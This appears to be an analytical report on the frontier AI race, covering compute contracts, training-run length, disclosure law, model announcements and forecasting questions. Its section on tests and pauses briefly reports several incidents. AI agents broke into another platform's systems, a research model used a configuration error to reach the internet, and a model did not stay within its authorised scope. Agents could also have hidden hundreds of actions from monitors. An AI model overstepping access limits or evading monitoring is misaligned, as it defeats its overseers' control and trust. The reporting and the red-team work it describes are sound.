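Cutting new orders has a slower effect. A company that stopped ordering chips in early 2027 would still receive the capacity it had already bought, so the cut would weaken its models mainly from 2028. The gap between it and its rivals would change a year or more after the funding problem began.

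### Ordering chips and finding power

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 18 months is an average for planning, and individual contracts vary widely. It signed its SpaceX deals between May and October 2026 and expects full capacity in December, so the wait from signing to full capacity is between two and seven months. These chips arrive quickly because SpaceX already has data centres. The additional Google-designed chips in the October filing are due between 2028 and 2031, a wait of roughly one to five years.

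A developer that needs compute urgently can therefore rent someone else's finished data centre if one is available, but the owner may want it back. According to Forlini, Anthropic has warned that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first, since they also compete with it. A delay at Amazon or Google could then slow Anthropic and speed up a rival.

New sites need electricity as well as chips. On 18 June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. New rules could shorten or lengthen the wait for a connection, so forecasts should allow a wide range of opening dates for a site that has chips on order but no agreed connection.

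Anthropic has offered to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use less power when demand peaks, according to IBTimes UK. It is still working out how to apply this to data centres it leases. Using less power at those times could lengthen a training run slightly. If a site shut down its chips for two hours every day, a 90-day run would take 98 days.

Sites also open in phases. For instance, TeraWulf will deliver the Kentucky site over 2027 and 2028. A company can serve customers or run experiments on the first chips while it waits for the rest. A large training run cannot start until enough similar chips are ready, so the date when they are ready matters more for a forecast than the date when the site opens.

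### Why very long training runs lose to later starts

A developer with too few chips could train for two years instead of three months. But if it waited to start, it could use more chips and better algorithms and finish sooner than the two-year run would, or finish at the same time with a better model.

Suppose training must end by a fixed date. The developer chooses its chips and algorithms on the first day and keeps them until the end. If the run lasts L years, it uses

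effective compute = R × L × e^(−gL)

Here R is the effective compute per year that the developer could use if it started at the deadline, and g is the continuous growth rate of that amount. The factor L rewards a longer run, while e^(−gL) is the penalty for starting earlier with fewer chips and worse algorithms. Taking the derivative with respect to L gives

R × e^(−gL) × (1 − gL)

This is zero when L = 1/g. Lengthening the run improves the model up to that point, because the extra training time helps more than the earlier start hurts, and makes it worse beyond that. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, g is ln G, so the best run lasts 1/ln G years.

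The right value of g depends on what improves while the developer waits. The table uses the growth rates from earlier sections.

| What improves | Growth per year | g | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar only | 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 30 months |
| The company's compute only | 4-fold | 1.39 | 8.7 months |
| Chip performance per dollar and algorithms (3-fold) | 4.5-fold | 1.50 | 8.0 months |
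| The company's compute and algorithms (3-fold) | 12-fold | 2.48 | 4.8 months |
| The company's compute and algorithms (10-fold) | 40-fold | 3.69 | 3.3 months |

A company with a fixed budget should therefore train for longer than one whose budget is growing quickly. The last two rows are the most relevant to leading companies, and give a best length of three to five months. The fivefold trend in training compute would be a poor choice for g, because longer training runs may account for part of it.

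The *International AI Safety Report* says that pretraining takes weeks or months, so actual runs seem to be at or below this length. Stopping early loses little effective compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a 90-day run reaches 90 per cent of the maximum and a 60-day run 74 per cent, but a one-year run reaches only 56 per cent and a two-year run 9 per cent.

Shorter runs also use fewer chip-hours. Under the same assumptions, the 90-day run needs 76 per cent as many as the 4.8-month run. A developer can use the chip-hours it saves to serve customers or test ideas for the next model.

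The formula assumes that the developer cannot change anything after the start. If it can add new chips during the run but must keep its original algorithms, the best length becomes

L = ln(1 + h/a) / h

Here h is the growth rate of the developer's compute and a is the rate of algorithmic progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, this gives 7.1 months. If the developer can also adopt better methods midway, it has even less reason to stop.

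The formula fits post-training less well because a company can keep applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, change the tasks as it learns, and release several versions along the way. The time from the start of pretraining to the last version can be much longer than five months. The limit applies best to a single pretraining run with a fixed design.

### Tests and pauses

Once a model works, its release depends on whether the developer considers it safe enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI restricted its own research until it had stronger safeguards.

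OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It later said it started the large run on 28 August. The disruption lasted longer than the two-week pause because many other research tasks had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

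A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research systems and found several previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

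OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released another flagship model by 18 November, so for between nine days and seven weeks its best public model was older than it had planned.

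The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, which gives a rough idea of what these delays cost.

| Delay at OpenAI | Length | Frontier progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training models meant for release | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement-learning run | At least 10 days | At least 0.4 points |
| Pause after the September incident | 11 days | 0.4 points |
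| No GPT-6.1 Astra before the next flagship | 9 to 48 days | 0.3 to 1.8 points |

All of these effects are smaller than the roughly 4.4-point difference needed to clearly distinguish two models on the index, so nobody could confirm them from published scores. They could still matter in a close race. The two pauses total 25 days, or 0.8 months, while OpenAI's recent leads over the next company lasted between 1.5 and 4.1 months. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped during the pauses, it would have lost between a fifth and a half of such a lead. The true loss was probably smaller because some work continued.

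The effect of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra on the public gap depends on how good the model was. Suppose OpenAI's best public model scored 160, a rival's scored 162 and the withheld model scored 164. The rival would lead by 2 points among public models, although OpenAI had the better model. In late October thezvi judged Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, but noted that Gemini 4 Argon and another model, Wonder, were still being evaluated. Google had announced Argon on 30 September with restricted access. A ranking of publicly available models at that time left out several of the strongest candidates.

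A pause in training also slows the developer's unreleased models, whereas withholding a finished model affects only what outsiders can see and buy. The developer may still use that model for research, as Anthropic's staff use Model 2. OpenAI has made such internal use harder. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

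Restricted versions have a smaller effect on the public gap. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so they should score about equally on ordinary tests. The restriction mainly hides differences in fields such as cybersecurity, where the safeguards block some of the work.

### The continuing cost of safeguards

Some safeguards slow every training run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model attempts each task many times. If all the compute in a run were monitored inference, a 90-day run would take 108 days on the same chips.

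A rival with equal chips and no monitoring would have 1.2 times as much usable compute. At G = 15, that is a 0.8-month advantage, about as long as OpenAI's two pauses combined. This is an upper estimate, because part of each run is not inference and monitoring may come to need less compute. But monitoring continues to use compute after training resumes.

Further holds are likely if developers follow their stated plans. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the risks before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Outside reviewers may also find problems. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used one flaw in OpenAI's systems to hide hundreds of actions from monitors (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the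 flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

Anthropic may also soon face additional safety rules. Its amended S-1 says that future models may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which Rijo says could trigger those rules. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's models are safe. But thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic has published no test for when Amodei's promise applies, so the promise is weak evidence for any particular delay.

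Large compute contracts make long pauses expensive. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, Anthropic spends $42 billion a year on compute for research, training and internal use. Leaving all that compute idle would waste about $1.3 billion over 11 days and $10.5 billion over three months. Anthropic could recover some of this money by using the chips to serve customers, who want more computing than it can now supply. A pause will cost more once Anthropic has enough capacity to meet that demand.

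The effect of a pause on the gap depends on which companies take part. If the leader stops for a month and its rival continues, a three-month lead shrinks to two months. If both stop for a month, the gap in points stays the same, but the lead measured in calendar time grows to four months, because the rival needs an extra month to reach the leader's present level.

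## Checking claims about model size in funding and company documents

Anthropic's statements about its contracts and cash are fairly easy to trust because they appear in an S-1, where a false statement could cost the company billions of dollars. Claims about the size of a future model usually come from pitch decks, investor memos and social media posts. The writers risk much less by being wrong, and they are often trying to persuade someone to invest.

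### What a false statement costs

The table ranks documents by how severe the consequences of a false statement can be for the author under US law, starting with the most severe. The ranking covers statements of fact that the author could have checked. The law is more lenient about honest predictions.

| Document | Who can act on a false statement | What often goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts and the S-1 | Buyers of the shares, who need not prove intent, and the SEC | Plans and expectations |
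| Later filings, such as annual reports | Investors who can prove intent or recklessness, and the SEC | Predictions |
| Signed contracts | The other party | Whether the supplier can deliver |
| Memos to investors | Investors who can prove intent or recklessness, and the SEC | Estimates of a rival's position |
| Pitch decks | The same, though most of the claims are predictions | Almost everything about future models |
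| Interviews and posts | Often nobody, unless the statement misleads people who trade the company's shares | Almost everything |

The Securities Act of 1933 contains the strictest rule. If an S-1 includes a materially false or misleading statement when it takes effect, buyers of the shares can claim their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, about $81 billion in total for Anthropic's shares. The rule applies to the version that took effect, so the last amendment deserves more weight than the confidential draft that reporters saw in September.

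For most other documents, investors have to rely on the general ban on securities fraud. It also covers private companies and informal statements, but investors must prove that the author lied or was reckless. Results vary even for the same statement. In 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over a post claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. In 2023 a jury rejected investors' claims over the same episode.

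A contract is good evidence of what two companies owe each other, because either can sue to enforce it. But outsiders rarely see the full text, and a press release may give only the deal's maximum possible value.

Audited accounts are the most reliable part of an S-1. Holland & Knight's *Should Your Company Go Public?* explains that current rules require three years of them from a company of Anthropic's size. But audits cover only what has already happened, and even an accurate figure can mislead if it is used for the wrong purpose. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives the company's 2025 net loss as $42 billion and its spending on compute and infrastructure as $7.33 billion. Roughly $34 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on financing that could convert into shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).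 Using the net loss as an estimate of compute spending would therefore give a figure almost six times the actual amount.

Other parts of an S-1 vary in how firmly they commit the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives the Amazon commitment as "at least" one amount, which is a minimum, and the SpaceX commitment as "up to" another, which is a maximum. The date by which Anthropic expects SpaceX's full capacity is a prediction, so late delivery would not by itself make the filing false.

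Market-size figures are the loosest numbers in these documents. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic effectively put its opportunity at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion in its own filing. Neither figure is a forecast of revenue, let alone of training compute, even though both appear in S-1 filings.

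### Predictions in an initial public offering

US law usually protects listed companies that make honest predictions. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a forward-looking statement from investors' lawsuits if the company identifies it as a prediction and adds meaningful warnings. If the company omits the warnings, investors still have to prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its S-1. SpaceX, which listed earlier in 2026 and now owns xAI, can rely on it for predictions about future Grok models.

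A company that is going public still has two main defences. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts may dismiss a claim over a prediction if specific warnings accompanied it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A sentence that begins "we believe" therefore exposes the company to less risk than a plain statement of fact.

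These rules discourage companies from publishing projections they might have to defend in court. If an S-1 contains no planned model size or release date, that is no evidence that the company lacks a plan.

The rules also encourage companies to list every danger they can think of. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) quotes Atkins describing risk factors as "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". When the SEC extended the requirement to annual reports in 2005, regulators expected two or three pages of risk factors. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90. Anthropic may have included the claim that it will lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement, which thezvi highlights, partly out of this defensive habit.

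Past events described in the filing are more useful than the warnings. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic knows whether that happened and could face claims if its account were false, so the disclosure is better evidence that security problems can delay its models than any general promise to be careful.

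Companies' promotional statements outside the prospectus around the time of an offering can also break the rules against selling shares too early, a violation known as "gun-jumping". Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) describes an SEC proposal to let companies make more ordinary business statements during this period.

OpenAI's S-1 may reveal less than Anthropic's. Holland & Knight says the SEC's proposals would let large companies go public with two years of audited accounts and would exempt newly listed companies from an auditor's review of their internal financial controls for at least five years. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) puts the expected final rules in early 2027, and OpenAI has postponed its listing to that year.

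### A checklist

Before checking a number, a forecaster should find the original wording. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion "in coming years". The version in The Korea Times has "in coming year", and the summary above it has "next year". Without the "s", commitments spread over many years look like annual spending, at about 70 times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. The payments due in the first year came to about $70 billion, even after Anthropic had signed many more contracts.

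Five questions then expose most of the problems with a claim:

1. Which quantity does it concern: parameters, FLOP, gigawatts, dollars or "times more capable"?
2. What is the baseline, and when was it current?
3. Do the money and the site exist yet?
4. What result, by what date, would show that the claim was wrong?
5. Who gains if people believe it?

None of the usual quantities gives a model's capability directly. The table lists the information a forecaster still needs for each.

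| Quantity claimed | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Parameters | How many the model uses for each token, and the number of training tokens |
| FLOP | Whether the total includes post-training, and how good the algorithms and data are |
| Gigawatts | The type of chip, the date the site starts running and the share used for training |
| Dollars | The period, whether the amount is a minimum or a maximum, and the share that buys compute |
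| "Times more capable" | The test and the model used for comparison |

"Ten times more capable" can mean very different amounts of progress if the document doesn't define it. Ten times the effective compute corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or roughly a year of frontier progress. Completing tasks that are ten times as long corresponds to about 17 points, if each doubling of task length still takes 5 points. Making a tenth as many errors would take about 3 million times as much compute, based on the estimate that halving the error rate takes 90 times as much.

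A claim also needs to be testable. A company can truthfully say it is "planning" to have a certain amount of capacity by 2030 even if it never builds any. "We will have 10 gigawatts running by the end of 2028" is a much better claim because an outsider can check it.

Knowing who gains from a claim helps to show what its author may have left out. On SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call in October 2026, Musk said that he had never seen a product grow as fast as Grok Bot, the company's AI agent. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports that he wrote on 1 November that serving it had cost too much relative to revenue. Both statements can be true. The later one deserves more weight because it was less flattering, though it also helped him justify tighter limits to annoyed customers.

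### Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic fundraising deck. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reports that Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion on a frontier model called "Claude-Next". The company planned to build it within 18 months and make it ten times more powerful than existing models. TechCrunch also reported that the model would need on the order of 10^25 FLOP and that Anthropic used clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs".

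The FLOP figure is the easiest to check. TechCrunch's article compared it with a poor baseline, describing 10^25 as several orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the day. Google's Minerva, announced in June 2022, had used about 3 × 10^24, so 10^25 was about three times as much. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about three weeks before the article appeared, and Epoch AI estimated that training it had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 5 × 10^25. On the central estimate, Anthropic was planning to train its next model with about half the compute of a model OpenAI was already selling.

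Anthropic may have written the deck before GPT-4 came out, and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Still, the case shows why a forecaster should compare a planned model with the models rivals will have when it is released. If frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year, it would have grown about elevenfold during the 18 months Anthropic allowed.

The deck's cost and hardware figures are compatible with its FLOP figure. Nvidia's A100, a common training chip at the time, has a peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 110 days. If each cost $2 an hour, the run would cost about $53 million, or 5 per cent of the planned $1 billion. Such a small share is plausible because developers use most of their compute for experiments and also have to pay their staff.

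Anthropic did not yet have the money. Its next round raised $450 million, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C*, which was less than half the planned cost of the model. But Anthropic raised more later, and it released Claude 3 Opus about 11 months after TechCrunch's report, well within the 18 months. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to overtake GPT-4 on the ECI, but nobody can tell whether it was "ten times more powerful" in the sense Anthropic meant.

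The deck's boldest claim was that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic said it believed this but gave no measure of "too far ahead". The claim could mean that one company will be out of reach of all the others, or that a small group will be out of reach of everyone else.

The record so far is evidence against a single winner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held the top position on the ECI during 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI's recent leads over the next company lasted only 1.5 to 4.1 months. A company about to become impossible to catch would probably have a longer lead.

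The group version of the claim has held up better. No company outside the group has taken the top position, and the best Chinese models have remained about seven months behind American ones. But a seven-month lead is hardly "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", and it has not clearly grown. More developers are also now within 100 Arena points of the leader.

Both versions still have to be tested against later cycles, because the claim is about what happens after companies have trained the best 2026 models. Some of those models came out only in November, and developers are using them to build the next ones. If automated research gives their owners a growing advantage, that advantage should be visible in the models of 2027 and 2028.

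A reasonable test would follow OpenAI, Google and Anthropic until the end of 2028. If another developer sets a new ECI record by then, the group version of the claim is wrong. If nobody does and the best outside developer has fallen more than a year behind, it will look much stronger. A delay that stays near seven months would support neither conclusion.

### OpenAI's 2026 compute memo

In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. It was planning 30 gigawatts for itself by 2030 and described its position as "materially ahead and widening".

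The ratio for 2025 is 1.36. If both companies used the same share of their capacity for training and had equally good chips and algorithms, the months formula gives

lead = 12 × ln 1.36 / ln 15 = 1.4 months

If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lead is 0.9 months. Both leads are small for what the memo presents as a structural advantage, and either would disappear if Anthropic's algorithms were 36 per cent more efficient. In June, two months after the memo, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's best model on the ECI.

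Whether the lead is widening depends on how fast OpenAI builds, and it could reach its 2030 target of 30 gigawatts by many paths. The table compares two of them with OpenAI's own estimates for Anthropic. In the first, OpenAI's capacity grows by a constant factor of about 1.74 a year, from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030. In the second, its capacity continues to triple every year. A negative lead means Anthropic is ahead.

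| End of year | Anthropic, gigawatts | OpenAI, steady path to 30 | Lead in months | OpenAI, tripling each year | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | 3–4 | 3.3 | −0.9 to 0.4 | 5.7 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| 2027 | 7–8 | 5.7 | −1.5 to −0.9 | 17.1 | 3.4 to 4.0 |

On the steady path, OpenAI loses its lead by the end of 2027 even though it reaches its target. To widen its lead as shown in the last column, it would need about 17 gigawatts by then. According to Kim, OpenAI had identified just over 8 gigawatts and, according to a source familiar with the plans, had "line of sight" on another 14. With only those 8 gigawatts running at the end of 2027, its lead would be between zero and 0.6 months.

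OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for its own capacity in 2025 is credible. OpenAI also published it in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and it roughly agrees with an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million chips. The two figures agree if those chips were on average about 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as an H100.

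Several things that matter for capability are missing from the comparison:

- It covers all computing, so it does not separate training from serving customers. In the public version, OpenAI itself argues that its revenue tracks its available compute. If Anthropic devoted 66 per cent of its capacity to research, training and internal use in 2025, as it did in early 2026, OpenAI would have needed to devote 49 per cent to match it.
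- A gigawatt of one company's chips may perform more FLOP than a gigawatt of the other's.
- It is unclear whether 1.9 and 1.4 gigawatts are averages for 2025 or year-end figures. For companies that grow this fast, the difference can be larger than the gap between them.
- The Anthropic figures are a rival's estimates, and Anthropic has signed new contracts since.

An Anthropic funding announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 from Google and Broadcom, and additional capacity from SpaceX. Much of this capacity will arrive after 2027, so the agreements do not prove that OpenAI's estimate was too low. But Anthropic's spending on compute has since grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If a dollar bought both companies the same capacity, OpenAI's ratio of 1.36 would have fallen to about 1.02 by the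 end of 2026.

OpenAI's planned capacity is also less certain than its past capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* notes that OpenAI was pausing a data-centre project in the UK at the time. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reporting by Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron that developers were delaying or cancelling roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States. Such delays could affect Anthropic too, so they make both companies' forecasts less reliable without showing which company will be ahead.

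OpenAI had an obvious reason to make the comparison, as Quartz (2026) points out, because both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic also had reasons to praise restraint. Kim quotes Dario Amodei complaining in December 2025 about competitors who were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. By the following autumn, Anthropic had signed compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

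OpenAI was right that a shortage of compute would limit Anthropic's products. Kim found that Claude was often unavailable in April, and Anthropic later acknowledged that demand had consistently exceeded its capacity. But a company can lose customers for lack of chips and still have the most capable model.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 5

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. The company said the model had nearly 2 trillion parameters and claimed that it outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Only 288 billion of the parameters were active for any one token, because models of this type use different parts of the network for different tokens.

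A common approximation converts such figures into training compute:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If Meta used 30 trillion tokens, about the size of its Llama 4 dataset, Behemoth would have taken 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using all 2 trillion parameters in the formula gives 3.6 × 10^26, which is seven times too high. The lower figure is about two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4 and a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released three months after Meta's announcement.

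Meta then postponed Behemoth and does not appear to have released it since. Outsiders could not repeat the company's tests, so the scores remained Meta's own claims about an unfinished model. A forecaster who had counted Behemoth as a frontier model in 2025 would have overestimated Meta's position.

Grok 5 is a clearer case because Musk gave a date. At an investor conference in November 2025, he said it would be released in the first quarter of 2026 and would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. Musk also said it would have 6 trillion parameters. A year later, the company had still not released it. The table compares this and other announcements with what followed.

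| Model | Announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 | November 2025: release by the end of March 2026 | Still unreleased in November 2026 |
| Grok V9-Medium, probably sold as Grok 4.5 | Early June 2026: public release in mid-June | Grok 4.5 came out in July |
| Grok 4.8 | September 2026: training to finish that week | Reinforcement learning was still under way on 10 November |
| Grok 4.8 | 10 November 2026: limited rollout that week | Some users gained access in November, but the model had no general release date |

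Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gives the size and planned date of V9-Medium, and Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* covers the July launch. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) is the source for the September claim about Grok 4.8. HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化* reports the limited access, and Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) found no release date, price or benchmark result as of 29 November.

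xAI kept improving its models while Grok 5 was delayed. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports one of these smaller updates, Grok 4.6, which was released on 12 August. The delays suggest that a date for the next small update is more reliable than a date for a much larger model several steps away.

"Finished training" is also ambiguous. In September, Musk may have meant that xAI was about to finish pretraining Grok 4.8. xAI had finished pretraining by 10 November, but the model still needed reinforcement learning. A forecaster who took Musk's words to mean that a release was imminent would have been at least two months early.

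The parameter counts leave even more room for error. Musk said Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, compared with 1.5 trillion for V9-Medium. If xAI trained it on 50 trillion tokens, its training compute could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP with a tenth of the parameters active to 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP with all of them active. More than half of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is below the estimate for Grok 4, so the larger parameter count alone does not show that xAI used more compute.

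Musk's latest forecast for Grok 5 could come true while xAI remained behind the frontier, because it compares Grok 5 with a model that is not Anthropic's strongest. On 10 November he said that Grok 5 should exceed Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and had introduced the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before Musk's post. If Grok 5 only just exceeds Opus 5.5 between 10 January and 10 February 2027, xAI will have taken 3.6 to 4.6 months to catch up with that model.

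## Forecasting the gap and scoring the forecast

Musk said that Grok 5 should exceed Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months, but he didn't specify a test. If Grok 5 turns out better at mathematics and worse at programming, he and his critics can disagree about whether he was right. Forecasters can avoid such disputes by agreeing beforehand on how to settle the question.

### Why a question has to fix the index

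The result of a bet on the capability gap can depend on which edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is used to settle it. Suppose two people had bet in April 2026 on whether the leading company would be at least 5 points ahead of every other company on 1 May. OpenAI was in front with GPT-5.5 Pro. Its lead was 2.7 points over Google in the scores published with Epoch AI's study of open-weight models, 4.98 points over Anthropic in the edition that accompanied Epoch AI's study of how long leaders last, and 5.8 points in the September edition. The answer would have been no in the first two editions and yes in the third, although the models had not changed.

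Scores published at a model's launch are especially likely to change. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. The edition with the study of leaders put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, and the September edition put Claude Fable 5 ahead again. Claude Opus 5 scored 159 at launch, according to Smol AI, and 161.6 in September.

The choice of index matters just as much. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set an ECI record of 169 at its September launch, up from 163. On Artificial Analysis's index, the same model scored about five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then revised its index, and by 9 September the two models were tied on it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

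A question that avoids these problems could read: "On 31 December 2027, how many ECI points will separate the best model of the leading company from the best model of any other company?" It also needs some rules:

1. All scores come from the first table that Epoch AI publishes on or after 1 March 2028. The two-month wait gives Epoch AI time to test models released in December.
2. A model counts if any paying customer could use it by 31 December 2027. Models for approved customers only, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, do not count.
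3. Companies under common ownership count as one.
4. A model without an ECI score does not count, even if it leads another index.
5. If Epoch AI has changed the scale, the forecaster converts the gap back to today's points.
6. If Epoch AI publishes no table by the end of June 2028, the question is void.

The conversion in the fifth rule uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart on the present scale:

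gap in today's points = new gap × 20 / (new score of GPT-5 − new score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

For example, if Epoch AI set the two models' scores to 100 and 200, a 15-point gap on the new scale would equal 3 points on today's scale.

Unreleased models need a separate forecasting question, because the answer can be very different. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 0.875 on the BenchCAD 2.0 test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594. Outsiders can settle such a question only if the companies later disclose what they had and when.

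### Three questions that are hard to settle

FutureSearch forecasts when OpenAI will release a "step change" model, defined as one that leads on more than half of major benchmarks for at least four weeks after release. It gives a 10 per cent chance by 15 January 2027, 25 per cent by 15 June 2027 and 50 per cent by 31 March 2028. Linear interpolation between the last two dates gives about 42 per cent by the end of 2027.

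The definition doesn't list the major benchmarks, so adding or dropping one test could change the answer. It also doesn't account for the size of the lead, so a model narrowly ahead on six of ten tests would qualify, but one far ahead on five and slightly behind on the rest would not. The deadline is ambiguous, since a model released on 1 January 2027 could not complete its four weeks by 15 January.

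On the ECI, OpenAI has always met the four-week condition, which FutureSearch considers very demanding. In the September table, each of the 13 OpenAI models that set a record from GPT-4 onwards stayed ahead of every rival's models for more than five weeks. Google's two record-setting models stayed ahead for 16 and 23 days. Leading on a majority of separate tests is probably the harder condition, because different companies are strong in different fields.

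FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written early that year, picks Anthropic as the top lab at the end of 2026. It forecasts the quality of each company's AI systems, "broadly construed", without naming an index to measure quality or giving a probability. It ranks five companies on models, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. Google has the best average rank, at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. FutureSearch puts Anthropic first by giving more weight to talent and automation, but doesn't specify how much. Anthropic ranks first only if talent and automation each get at least 1.75 times the weight of each of the other three factors.

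The third question is whether a Chinese laboratory will take the lead. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, from an annual industry review, predicts that one will overtake American companies on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. First place on either would be easy to check, but the prediction also requires the result to survive routine updates and affect practitioners' perceptions. The review doesn't specify how long the result must last or how to measure perceptions.

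### How much a new record adds

A forecaster can start with how much past models beat the previous record by. Epoch AI's September table has 17 new records after GPT-4, ending with Claude Fable 5. The median improvement was 2.0 points, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year, and the smallest was 0.3 points.

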